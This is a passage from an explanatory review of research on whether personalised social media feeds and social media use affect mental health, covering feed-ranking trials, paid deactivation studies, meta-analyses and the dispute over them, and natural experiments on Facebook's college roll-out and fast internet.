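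Neither trial tested the content that worries parents most, such as videos about dieting. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* (Solheim and Wang, 2026) registers an experiment on weight-loss and body-positive videos, which has no results yet. It would show at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 ten minutes of TikTok videos, with one of these types mixed in for some of them, and then measure their mood and body image. Solheim and Wang report that in their earlier field experiment, algorithms recommended more weight-loss content to users who had shown an interest in body positivity.

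### The sleep-reminder experiment

Luo and colleagues studied a sleep-reminder campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The campaign backfired, raising late-night use. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for five seconds or longer.

The platform recruited 28 celebrities, among them actors, singers and a pianist, to record the reminders, which mostly lasted less than thirty seconds. It randomly chose 10% of its users for the treatment group. For those users, the software added a small bonus to the score of every reminder clip:

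score = usual score + b

The bonus b applied only between one and five in the morning. It made a reminder more likely to outrank the other candidate videos, but did not guarantee that one would appear. It ended once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed, so at most one video was there because of the bonus.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. Some users in the control group saw a reminder through the ordinary ranking, but far fewer:

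| | Treatment group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a reminder | 18.48% | 2.26% |
| Late-night use, campaign week | 14.75% higher | – |
| Total use, campaign week | 2.18% higher | – |
| Total use, weeks 1 to 6 afterwards | About 0.8 to 1% higher | – |
| Late-night use, week 8 afterwards | 3.6% higher | – |

Only about 16% of the treatment group saw a reminder because of the boost. If it affected nobody else, the average increase must have come from those people, whose late-night use would have risen by about 93% and total use by 13.5%. Two checks support the random assignment. People who never opened the app at night behaved the same in both groups, and time spent on live broadcasts, which the boost did not apply to, did not change.

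After the campaign, users in the treatment group received more videos about games, anime and sports, which people who like celebrity videos also tend to watch, and fewer about books, cars and the military. This fits the explanation Luo and colleagues favour, that the reminders gave the recommender new evidence about who liked celebrity videos.

The clips may instead have worked as advertisements for celebrity content, or people may have enjoyed the novelty. Luo and colleagues argue that novelty would have worn off when the clips stopped, and would not have changed the mix of recommendations across 38 categories. They also found that people watched a larger share of what the feed offered them. This is consistent with the feed matching their tastes better, but the clips could also have changed their tastes.

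The changes in the feed look small next to the changes in use. Games rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%. Even if the whole increase went to the 16% of users whom the boost reached, each of them would have been shown only about four more games videos a day out of 400. The changes in use could also have partly caused the changes in the feed, because the platform's ranking takes account of the time of day, and people who stayed up later for any reason would have received a different mix of videos.

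The experiment did not measure sleep or mood. Late-night use is a reasonable sign of lost sleep, but some of these people would have been awake anyway, perhaps on another app. The experiment's main lesson is that trials need to keep tracking people after the campaign ends. Changing a feed for a week altered people's use for two months, partly because the system kept adapting, and a trial that stopped with the campaign would have missed most of this.

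### What personalisation adds to the platform

| Trial | Participants and length | Change to the feed | Use | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekker and colleagues | 88, two weeks | Less personalised TikTok in week two | Fell | Less enjoyment; mental health not reported |
| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612, two weeks | TikTok personalisation off | Problematic use fell | No measurable effect on mental health |
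| First Douyin trial | About 225, four weeks | Logged out | Fell afterwards | Lower mental health reported only for those who quit |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, three months | Time order | Fell substantially | Not reported |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965, seven weeks | Algorithm on or off on X | Higher with the algorithm on | No significant effect |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386, six months | Five alternative rankings | Tiny changes, up and down | No effect |
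| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 664, six weeks | Toxic posts hidden | Not a main outcome | Worse by 0.15 SD |
| Luo and colleagues | 200,000, one week | Sleep reminders boosted | Rose | Not measured |

These trials give good evidence that personalised ranking holds people's attention. Use fell when researchers removed it on TikTok, Douyin, Facebook and Instagram, and rose when they introduced it on X. Some people also feel more in control without it, as we would expect if ranking exploits impulses, but they enjoy the feed less, as we would expect if ranking finds things they like. Ranking could be doing both to the same person.

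Evidence that personalisation itself damages mental health is missing. Only the TikTok trial in the EU, the small Douyin trial and the X trial compared a personalised feed with a less personalised one and measured mental health or well-being. None of them reported a gain from removing personalisation, but none was large enough to rule out a gain as big as the one from quitting Facebook. These results support neither the claim that the algorithm causes depression nor the claim that it is harmless. Stray and colleagues recruited adults and the second Douyin trial excluded anyone under 18, so their results may not apply to adolescents.

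### Why short trials miss slow harm

Suppose a personalised feed lowers its users' well-being by 0.2 SD over four years, at a constant rate. Researchers recruit people who are new to the platform and give half of them a non-personalised feed. The longer they wait to measure well-being, the larger the difference between the groups and the fewer people they need for an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Length of trial | Difference by the end | Participants needed |
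|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.002 SD | 8.5 million |
| Three months | 0.0125 SD | 200,000 |
| Six months | 0.025 SD | 50,000 |
| One year | 0.05 SD | 12,500 |
| Four years | 0.2 SD | 800 |

The example is invented, but the problem applies to any harm that builds up gradually. A two-week trial could never detect it, and even a six-month trial with 9,386 people probably would not. Stray and colleagues suspect that their results show the settled effect of the new rankings, because users take about three months to respond to changes on a platform. That may be true of how much people use a platform, but damage that accumulates does not level off in the same time. Joshua Tucker, who worked on the 2020 election study, told Marketplace that two years of chronological feeds might have given a different answer from three months.

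Time spent on an app can change slowly. Researchers at the University of Washington collected data from 347 TikTok users and found that average daily time on the app rose from about 29 minutes on the first day to 50 minutes after 120 days, according to UW News (2024). Average daily use therefore grew by a little over a minute each week, which a two-week trial would hardly detect. The study had no comparison group, so the rise might reflect new friends or a growing habit as much as better personalisation.

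Most trials also start with experienced users and remove something from their feeds, so they could miss any harm that continues after the personalised feed is gone. They are better at detecting fast effects, and their results are evidence against the idea that personalised feeds make most adults much more depressed within weeks.

Even a longer trial would change the feed for only a few people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking also affects what people post. A participant with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who want the algorithm to promote them, and still has friends who use the personalised version. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a change to have a larger effect on political hostility if a platform makes it for everyone. The same could be true of mental health, but a trial that changes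 only individual users' feeds cannot test this.

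## Experiments in which people cut down or quit

The trials in the previous section changed the feed but left people on the platform. Other researchers have tested the effect of the whole platform by paying people to leave it or asking them to use it less. Dozens of these trials have measured mental health, and most report an improvement. Researchers disagree about how large the improvement is and how much of it comes from the way the trials were run.

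### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks, ending just after the midterm elections of November 2018. Deactivation hides an account until its owner logs in again. The recruitment advertisement offered $30 for a study of "internet browsing" and did not mention social media, so it did not especially attract people who already wanted to quit.

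All participants named the smallest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook, and about 61% named less than $102. From this group, the researchers randomly chose 580 people to receive $102 for staying off and compared them with 1,081 others in the group who did not get the offer. They used a program to check the first group's profile pages about four times a day, and the accounts were inactive on 90% of checks. Fewer than 2% of participants missed the final survey.

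People who left Facebook scored 0.09 standard deviations (SD) higher on an index of well-being. Life satisfaction rose by 0.12 SD and happiness by 0.08, while anxiety fell by 0.10 and depression by 0.09. On the original seven-point happiness scale, the average went from 4.47 to about 4.59.

The researchers also sent daily text messages asking people how they felt at that moment. These answers improved by only 0.01 to 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The final survey asked about the previous four weeks, and people who have just managed a month without Facebook may remember the month as better than it felt at the time.

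Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family, and they used other social media less. They also spent 15% less time on news and did worse on a news quiz. Several weeks after the trial, they reported using the Facebook app 12 minutes a day less than the control group, or 23% less. Among iPhone users who copied their usage time from their phone's settings, the fall was 8% and could be due to chance.

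On average, people in the trial felt slightly better after leaving, and about 80% said that leaving had been good for them. The collective trap described earlier predicts instead that a person who leaves alone, while friends stay, will feel worse. However, the trial excluded the 39% who wanted $102 or more to leave, and they may have the most to lose.

### Leaving Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election

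Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a much larger version with Meta before the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% of each group could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week.

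This control group strengthens the design because everyone joined a study that involved deactivating an account, so the two groups had more similar expectations than if one had quit and the other had done nothing. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

| Effect of staying off for the extra five weeks | Facebook | Instagram |
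|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Overall emotional state | 0.060 SD better | 0.041 SD better |
| Happiness | 0.064 SD better | 0.044 SD better |
| Depression | 0.039 SD better | 0.026 SD better, could be chance |
| Anxiety | 0.028 SD better, could be chance | 0.024 SD better, could be chance |
| Time on the platform's app | 37 minutes a day less | 20 minutes a day less |
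| Time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day less | No detectable change |

The Facebook estimate for overall emotional state has a margin of error of only about 0.03 SD. The Instagram estimate is less secure. The wider project tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, so some would look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, the Instagram result no longer met the significance threshold they had set in advance.

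People who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. The trial therefore measured the effect of replacing Instagram with other apps, which may be much smaller than the effect of spending less time on a phone.

The average may also hide a difference between groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

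Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, so the results may not apply to typical users. Several co-authors worked for Meta, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication, as it could with its own deactivation study, which it left unpublished. The control group's mood worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election, so leaving may have helped people avoid some of the stress of that period. But people who were more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more, which is some evidence against this.

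### How much use people would rather avoid

The *Digital Addiction* trial, which supplied the habit model described earlier, examined how much time on an app people regret, which a trial of quitting does not show. It combined two experiments with a model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

In one experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. An app on their phones measured the time. Use fell by 56 minutes a day compared with the control group. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This slow return is the evidence for habit, and its speed gives the two numbers in the model:

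share of habit that survives three weeks = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.3

extra use per unit of habit = 19/(0.3 × 56) ≈ 1.15

The fraction 19/56 is the part of a cut in use that carries into the next period through habit. The fraction 12/19 contains that same part plus whatever remains of the older habit, so subtracting one from the other isolates what remains. (The researchers used unrounded figures, so these sums come out slightly differently.)

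In the other experiment, the app let people set their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 78% of people set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. This group used the apps about 24 minutes a day less than the control group. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to want such a limit, so Allcott and colleagues treated the whole 24 minutes as the direct effect of temptation. Habit roughly doubles this over time, which gives the 31%, or 48 minutes a day.

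About half of the 31% is thus a fall in use that the researchers observed. The rest is the model's projection, which the results did not support, because the effect of the limits shrank slightly over time. However, the limits may not have removed all temptation, in which case the true figure would be higher. Most of the paper's 19 alternative calculations also give a higher figure.

The figure is an average, and people vary widely. In a 2026 account of the trial, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The surveys guided people through setting a limit, and a setting hidden in a menu would probably have less effect. The trial also left out TikTok, and short videos have spread widely since 2020.

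Cutting unwanted use did not clearly make people less depressed. The payments improved overall well-being by 0.09 SD. The limits improved it by 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance. Most of the gain was in concentration. Neither significantly affected happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, although both lowered scores on a phone addiction questionnaire.

### What the reviews of trials find

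A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled trials in which people limited or quit social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) covers only trials that measured depression. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, posted in June 2026, is the largest of the three.

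| Review | Evidence | Average improvement | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, 5,544 people | Well-being: 0.17 SD | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* | 10 trials, 1,491 people | Depression: 0.25 SD | 0.10 to 0.41 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 studies, 7,160 people | Depression: 0.22 SD | 0.12 to 0.32 |
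| | | Anxiety: 0.19 SD | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| | | Well-being: 0.36 SD | 0.10 to 0.63 |

These averages are roughly three to six times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. The reviews draw on the same small literature, so they confirm one another less strongly than it might seem. None of them can have included the full 2020 deactivation trial, because each has fewer participants in total than the Facebook half of that trial.

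### Why the estimates differ

In the large 2018 trial, the effect on depression was the same as the effect on overall well-being, and in the large 2020 trial it was smaller than the effect on happiness. These results do not support the view that social media mainly causes depression, in which case one might expect reviews of depression to find larger effects than trials of general well-being.

How researchers handle people who break the rules probably explains more. Only four of the ten trials in the 2025 depression review kept these people in the analysis. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* reports that the rules are hard to follow. Researchers asked young adults who averaged nearly three hours a day on social media to stay under 30 minutes. Of the 346 people who provided later data, only 10% managed it in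 even one week of the study. In another trial, which set a one-hour limit and sent daily reminders, more than half never met the target on any of the 21 days. Well-being did not improve in any of these trials.

Hardly anyone cut down, so that result does not show that cutting down is useless. It also shows that researchers who analyse only the people who succeed are comparing a determined minority with an ordinary control group, and determined people may have been about to feel better anyway. The trials that paid people to deactivate their accounts mostly avoid this problem, because people largely complied and the researchers kept those who did not in the analysis.

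People who quit Instagram also know they have quit, whereas patients in a blinded drug trial do not know whether they have the real pill. Someone who has read that social media causes depression may therefore report feeling better only because they expect to. Plackett, Blyth and Schartau (2023), in *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, rated 22 of 23 studies as low quality, largely because of this problem and the way the studies selected participants. Nine of the 23 found an improvement.

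Publication bias is another possible cause. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, and journals tend to prefer significant results. Allcott and colleagues found that the effects in seven earlier trials of giving up social media for at least a week ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a trial of 140, with a precision-weighted average of 0.11 SD. Adjusting for missing studies lowered the 2025 depression review's estimate only from 0.28 to 0.25, but ten trials are too few for a test of missing studies to detect much.

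The reviews also combine trials in which people cut down with trials in which they quit. In the depression review, seven trials of limited use had an average effect of 0.33 SD. Trials of complete abstinence had about half that effect, and both this smaller effect and the difference between the two types of trial could be due to chance. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people who cut down keep in touch with friends and lose mainly the time they valued least. The Douyin trial, in which people who gave up the app reported worse mental health, fits this explanation. But abstinence clearly did some good in the two large Facebook trials, and *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes a trial in which a limit of ten minutes a day for nine weeks did not improve well-being.

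The type of media people give up may matter as much as the amount. In *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?*, Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024) asked some people to restrict all digital media and others to restrict only social media. The first group reported higher life satisfaction and less loneliness and stress, while the second gained little and reported more negative emotion. Like the Instagram users who moved to other apps, people who give up only social media may replace it with something no better.

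### The dispute over 0.088

The most disputed study is a 2024 meta-analysis by Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University. Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations from using social media less, with a confidence interval of −0.018 to 0.197. Because the interval includes zero, he concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that cutting down would improve adolescents' mental health.

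The main proponent of that claim is the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames social media for much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression. Haidt and Zach Rausch published a series of replies in the newsletter After Babel. Critics pointed out that the first post averaged the studies without weighting them by size, as Rausch and Haidt acknowledge in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. In a later After Babel post, David Stein reran Ferguson's weighted analysis with corrections.

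One correction concerned a laboratory study in which some people used social media for 30 minutes and others sat alone with nothing to do. The social media users' mood got worse, but Ferguson compared them with the bored group and counted the study as strong evidence that social media is good for people. Correcting this study's effect raised the average to 0.106, with a range that no longer included zero. After Stein corrected another effect and three sample sizes and removed two studies that did not meet Ferguson's own criteria, the average was 0.146, with a range of 0.048 to 0.244. Ferguson told Rausch and Haidt that the article had some errors, including in sample sizes, and promised corrections.

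Stein also took the 11 studies that measured depression or anxiety, all of which lasted at least a week, and found an average effect of 0.26. This is weaker evidence than the corrections, because Ferguson had given each study a single figure averaged across several outcomes. These 11 figures therefore mix depression with other things, and Stein warns against relying on them.

Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) used the same data in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* to test the effect of duration. They removed seven studies that had not asked people to cut down or quit. In the rest, breaks of less than a week made mental health worse by 0.175 SD, and longer breaks improved it by 0.156 SD. Averaging the two would hide these opposite effects. Jané argues similarly in *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"* that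 an average effect of 0.088 does not mean every intervention has that effect.

Rausch and Haidt expect this pattern, because a person who stops an addictive activity goes through withdrawal before feeling better. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) compare this to smoking in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. In a two-week trial of quitting, smokers would become irritable and gain weight, and a careless reader might conclude that cigarettes are good for people. The evidence that social media works this way is mixed. The June 2026 review found larger effects on depression in longer trials, while the two 2025 reviews found no consistent effect of length. In the 2018 Facebook trial, the text messages showed no early dip, and the estimated benefit was if anything largest in the first week.

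Much of the dispute is about what to call a small effect. Ferguson's average of 0.088 is almost the same as the 0.09 found in the 2018 trial, which its researchers described as a small but significant improvement. A range from slightly below zero to 0.197 cannot show that the effect is zero, and the corrections do not make it large. The two big deactivation trials deserve more weight than any of these averages, because their researchers checked compliance themselves and published their plans in advance. They suggest a benefit between 0.04 and 0.09 SD for adults who leave one platform for a few weeks.

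### What effects of this size mean

In the trial that hid toxic posts, 0.15 SD was about one point on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The table uses that scale and assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that 20% of people start above a cut-off for depression.

| Improvement | Average person's rank among 100 people | Change in depression score | Share above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
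| None | 50th | 0 | 20% |
| 0.05 SD | 52nd | 0.3 points | 18.6% |
| 0.10 SD | 54th | 0.7 points | 17.3% |
| 0.25 SD | 60th | 1.7 points | 13.8% |

An individual would not notice an improvement of 0.05 SD. Allcott and colleagues describe the average effect in their 2020 trial as equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The effect is about a fifth of the average for psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training. Even 0.25 SD would be a modest change for most people.

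Effects of this size matter more for a whole country. Among 10 million young adults, an improvement of 0.05 SD would bring about 140,000 people below the cut-off, and 0.25 SD about 620,000. Where the true effect falls in this range therefore makes a large difference to policy.

The June 2026 review estimates that a short-term worldwide cut in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms and 15.4% of cases of anxiety symptoms. This estimate extrapolates from a few thousand mostly college-aged volunteers to billions of people. It also depends heavily on the effect size. In the example above, the review's effect of 0.22 SD would bring 28% of the people who are over the cut-off below it, while the 0.039 SD found for depression in the 2020 Facebook trial would do so for about 5%.

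Felton's two cautions apply to all these figures. Quitting may not undo the effects of joining, and one person quitting differs from everyone quitting. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the first by comparing a short trial of quitting to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would remember nearly all their vocabulary, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

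### Who is missing from the trials

Almost all the evidence comes from adults. The two deactivation trials and the *Digital Addiction* trial recruited adults, and participants in the *Digital Addiction* trial were 34 on average. The samples in the review by Burnell and colleagues were all college students or adults, with an average age of 23, and 70% of participants were female. The average age in the 2025 depression review was 24. *Logging Out or Leaning In?*, a Canadian trial of 393 people aged 17 to 29, is one of the few to include anyone under 18.

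Results from adults may not apply to teenagers. Allcott and colleagues suggest that young people form habits more easily and are less aware of their self-control problems, but may also gain more from the entertainment and company that social media provide. The payments and limits had similar effects among participants under 30, whose average age was 24, but this cannot show how 14-year-olds would respond.

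Most trials also took place in the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to ask people in 23 countries to cut their social media use for two weeks, after pilot trials with 894 people in three countries. The AXA Research Fund puts the planned sample at more than 8,000 people. A trial of that size could show whether the effect differs between countries.

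## Natural experiments on whole communities

People who doubt that social media damaged a generation's mental health often cite the small effects in trials of quitting. Felton argues that these trials cannot settle the question, because the worry is about what happened when almost every teenager joined and stayed for years. Nobody can repeat that as an experiment, but platforms and fast internet reached some communities before others, so researchers can compare places that got them early with places that got them later.

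### Why one person quitting is a limited test

Felton's main example is a teenager called Alice. Suppose she is 16 and joined social media at 14. A trial compares three more weeks of use with three weeks off, both after two years of use. To learn what social media has done to Alice, researchers would have to compare those two years with two years in which she never joined. The trial therefore measures the effect of quitting for three weeks, but the worry is about the effect of joining and using social media for years.

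The trial also leaves Alice's friends online. Felton distinguishes a local intervention, which changes one person's use, from a global one, which changes a whole community's:

local effect = Alice's score if she alone quits − her score if nobody quits

global effect = Alice's score if everybody quits − her score if nobody quits

The two are equal only if other people's use makes no difference to Alice. Felton compares her to someone who gives up smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers, and who still breathes their smoke. (The comparison concerns the design of the studies, and Felton warns against reading it as a claim that social media is as harmful as cigarettes.)

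Other people's social media use could affect Alice in at least four ways. Friends may show her posts when they meet. Their low mood may spread to her, for instance if they dwell on their worries together. If they socialise mainly online, she may miss out and have fewer chances to see them in person, which is the collective trap described earlier. Finally, institutions adapt. If gloomy stories travel further on social media, the newspapers she reads may print more of them. Adaptation can also help her, for example if public pressure makes companies remove harmful posts.

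These spillovers can make a trial misleading. Suppose Alice has a depression score of 10. Her own use adds 1 point to it and her classmates' use adds 2, while being the only one without an account would add 0.5. If she quits alone, her score falls to 9.5, and a trial would measure a benefit of half a point. If the whole school quits, it falls to 7. But if her classmates' use instead lowers her score by 1 point, perhaps because they find support online and are better company, her score stays at 10 when the whole school quits.

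A trial that finds a small effect from quitting social media is therefore weak evidence that social media has had a small effect on society. It is not evidence of a large effect either, and Felton does not endorse the claim that social media caused most of the decline in teenage mental health.

The ideal test would encourage whole schools of children who had never used social media to stay off it for years, and leave other schools alone. But few pupils would comply, and they would have friends at the other schools. Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani (2026) ran a more modest study in Indonesia of people deactivating their accounts together. Yaputra (2026), in *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health*, describes what is apparently the same study, with 1,502 social media users from 30 provincial capitals. Felton calls the results suggestive evidence that people gain more when they quit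 as a group. However, only about a third of the people around each main participant deactivated.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. Until then, students needed a college email address to join. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, found the opening dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They matched the dates to a national survey of student health with more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile, and in early 2006 the average user logged in six times a day.

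A comparison of students with and without accounts would mislead, because unhappy students may use Facebook more. A comparison of one college before and after Facebook would mix its effect with everything else that changed in those years. Braghieri and colleagues combined the two in a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of Facebook = change at colleges that gained access − change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same

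Suppose a score for poor mental health rises from 0.10 to 0.22 SD at a college that got Facebook in autumn 2004, and from 0.02 to 0.05 SD at one that did not have it yet. The estimated effect is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09 SD. The colleges can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their scores would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.065. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They also estimate that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students with depression by 2 percentage points, from 25%, and the share with generalised anxiety disorder by 2 points, from 16%. These are averages across all students, including the minority who never joined Facebook.

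Facebook admitted selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. If their mental health had also been declining faster, the estimate would have wrongly included that decline as an effect of Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of a faster decline in the eight semesters before Facebook arrived. When they allowed each group of colleges to follow its own trend, the estimate fell only slightly, to 0.077 SD.

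They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had enrolled in different years and so had had access for different lengths of time. This comparison does not assume that different colleges followed the same trend. If anything, the harm grew with longer access, up to two and a half years. This is some of the best evidence that the damage builds up, although it covers only a few years of use.

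The harm was greatest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at high risk of mental illness, and more of them reported being diagnosed with depression, having therapy or taking antidepressants. The effect was also larger among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook made it easier for students to compare their lives unfavourably with other people's.

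The survey had no question about who used Facebook, its measures are self-reported, and only about 37% of invited students responded. Even so, this is stronger evidence of harm than any single trial of quitting, because it covers a whole community joining Facebook, and the students did not know they were part of an experiment.

Facebook's arrival at colleges raised reports of severe depression by 0.07 standard deviations, while the 2018 trial in which individuals left Facebook lowered depression by 0.09. The similarity of these estimates does not suggest that spillovers between friends are large. Braghieri and colleagues note that we would expect similar estimates if the harm came mainly from people's own use, but they warn that the studies differ in period, participants and method. A comparison between campuses also misses any effect of changes in national news or culture, because these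 reach every college at once.

Most of the colleges had access to Facebook by the end of 2005, before it launched its News Feed in September 2006. The comparison between colleges with and without Facebook therefore mainly concerns a site where students looked up one another's profiles on a computer. Personalised ranking played little or no part in this harm, so a chronological feed might not prevent it.

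### Fast internet and young people

Other economists have studied the spread of fast internet, on the assumption that people use social media more when photos and videos load quickly. *High speed internet and the widening gender gap in adolescent mental health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernández-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) compares Spanish provinces that got fibre at different times. *The effect of broadband Internet on the gender gap in mental health* (Golin, 2022) uses the technical layout of Germany's telecommunication network to predict which survey participants could get broadband. According to Columbia Business School, Donati, Durante and colleagues linked Italian hospital records to the arrival of broadband in each municipality.

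| Country | What researchers measured | Effect of fast internet |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2007–2019 | Hospital diagnoses of behavioural and mental health problems in adolescents | Rose among girls, no significant change among boys |
| Spain, 2007–2019 | Adolescent suicide | Rose, more among girls |
| Germany | Mental health in a national survey | Worse among women, mainly those aged 17 to 30, with no effect on men |
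| Italy, 2001–2013 | Hospital diagnoses of mental health problems | Rose, particularly among people who got access at younger ages |

The pattern by age and sex matches what people who blame social media would expect. In Spain, fibre also increased addictive internet use and cut the time spent sleeping, doing homework and seeing family and friends, and girls accounted for these changes. Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues found no increase in online bullying. These findings support the displacement account described earlier.

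Hospital diagnoses can rise without more people being ill, since families with a fast connection might recognise symptoms sooner or find a doctor more easily. The rise in suicide in Spain is harder to explain this way. A national change in how doctors record illness cannot explain the results unless it happened to reach each place at the same time as the cables.

Fast internet also brings games, films, shopping and jobs, which have their own effects. Johnson and Persico found that broadband improved well-being and reduced suicides in the United States between 2000 and 2008, which they attribute mainly to lower unemployment and poverty. The studies may all be right, since broadband can help a town's economy while harming some of its teenagers, and Johnson and Persico's study period ended before Instagram launched.

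The periods these studies cover also limit what they show about feeds. The Italian data end in 2013. The Spanish data run to 2019 and include the years when, according to VoxEU, Instagram, TikTok, Netflix and HBO became popular with teenagers. The Spanish study is therefore the most relevant to today's video feeds, but it cannot separate the effects of TikTok from those of Netflix, or of TikTok's ranking from those of the rest of the app.

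*Social media and suicide* (Du and Renault, 2024) found that Twitter had no significant effect on suicide rates after accounting for differences between counties such as age, poverty and unemployment. Twitter gained a burst of users at a festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2007, and counties where more of the festival's followers joined that month still had more Twitter users in 2015. Du and Renault used this pattern to compare the change in suicide rates across 425 counties from 1999–2005 to 2008–2020. Their main estimate is compatible with anything from a 10% fall to a 2.5% rise in the suicide rate for each doubling of Twitter users. The figures cover all ages, so they could hide a rise among teenagers, and Twitter consisted mostly of short text posts.

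### Could social media explain the rise since 2012?

In their World Happiness Report chapter *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media platforms are not safe for adolescents today. They argue separately that the platforms' spread in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed in many Western countries, though they admit that this is harder to prove. They say they are arguing for the prosecution, and they ask readers to apply the standard of a civil court, which is whether a claim is more likely true than not.

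Their case for the second answer begins with an estimate that lost sleep, harassment, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and compulsive use together harm more than ten million American adolescents a year. Harm on this scale could plausibly affect national figures. But the estimate cannot show how much depression rose, because most people who lose sleep or receive an unpleasant message do not become depressed, and the count leaves out anyone the platforms helped.

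Haidt and Rausch also take the average benefit found in trials of cutting down on social media, 0.22 SD in the review by Burnell and colleagues, and apply it to a well-being scale with a mean of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD reduces that to about 5%, which is roughly a third fewer cases. If everyone then went back to social media, the number of cases would rise by about half. With the 0.06 SD benefit from the large 2020 Facebook trial, cases would fall by only about a tenth.

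The same method gives a rough estimate of how large an effect would explain the trend. According to Braghieri and colleagues, the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Suppose 8% had one in 2008, so about 14.6% did in 2018, and social media worsened everyone's mental health by the same amount over that decade.

| Worsening of mental health | Source of the figure | Share of the rise explained |
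|---|---|---|
| 0.06 SD | People leaving Facebook in 2020 | 14% |
| 0.085 SD | Facebook's arrival at colleges | 20% |
| 0.22 SD | Review of trials, as Haidt and Rausch use it | 57% |
| 0.35 SD | The size needed to explain all of it | 100% |

These shares are probably too high for that decade, because many young adults already used Facebook in 2008. They could be too low if spillovers are large or if harm accumulates. Haidt and Rausch believe both are true, and add that puberty may be a sensitive period when heavy use does lasting damage. All three are possible, but the roll-out at colleges shows little sign of large spillovers, and it did not include children going through puberty.

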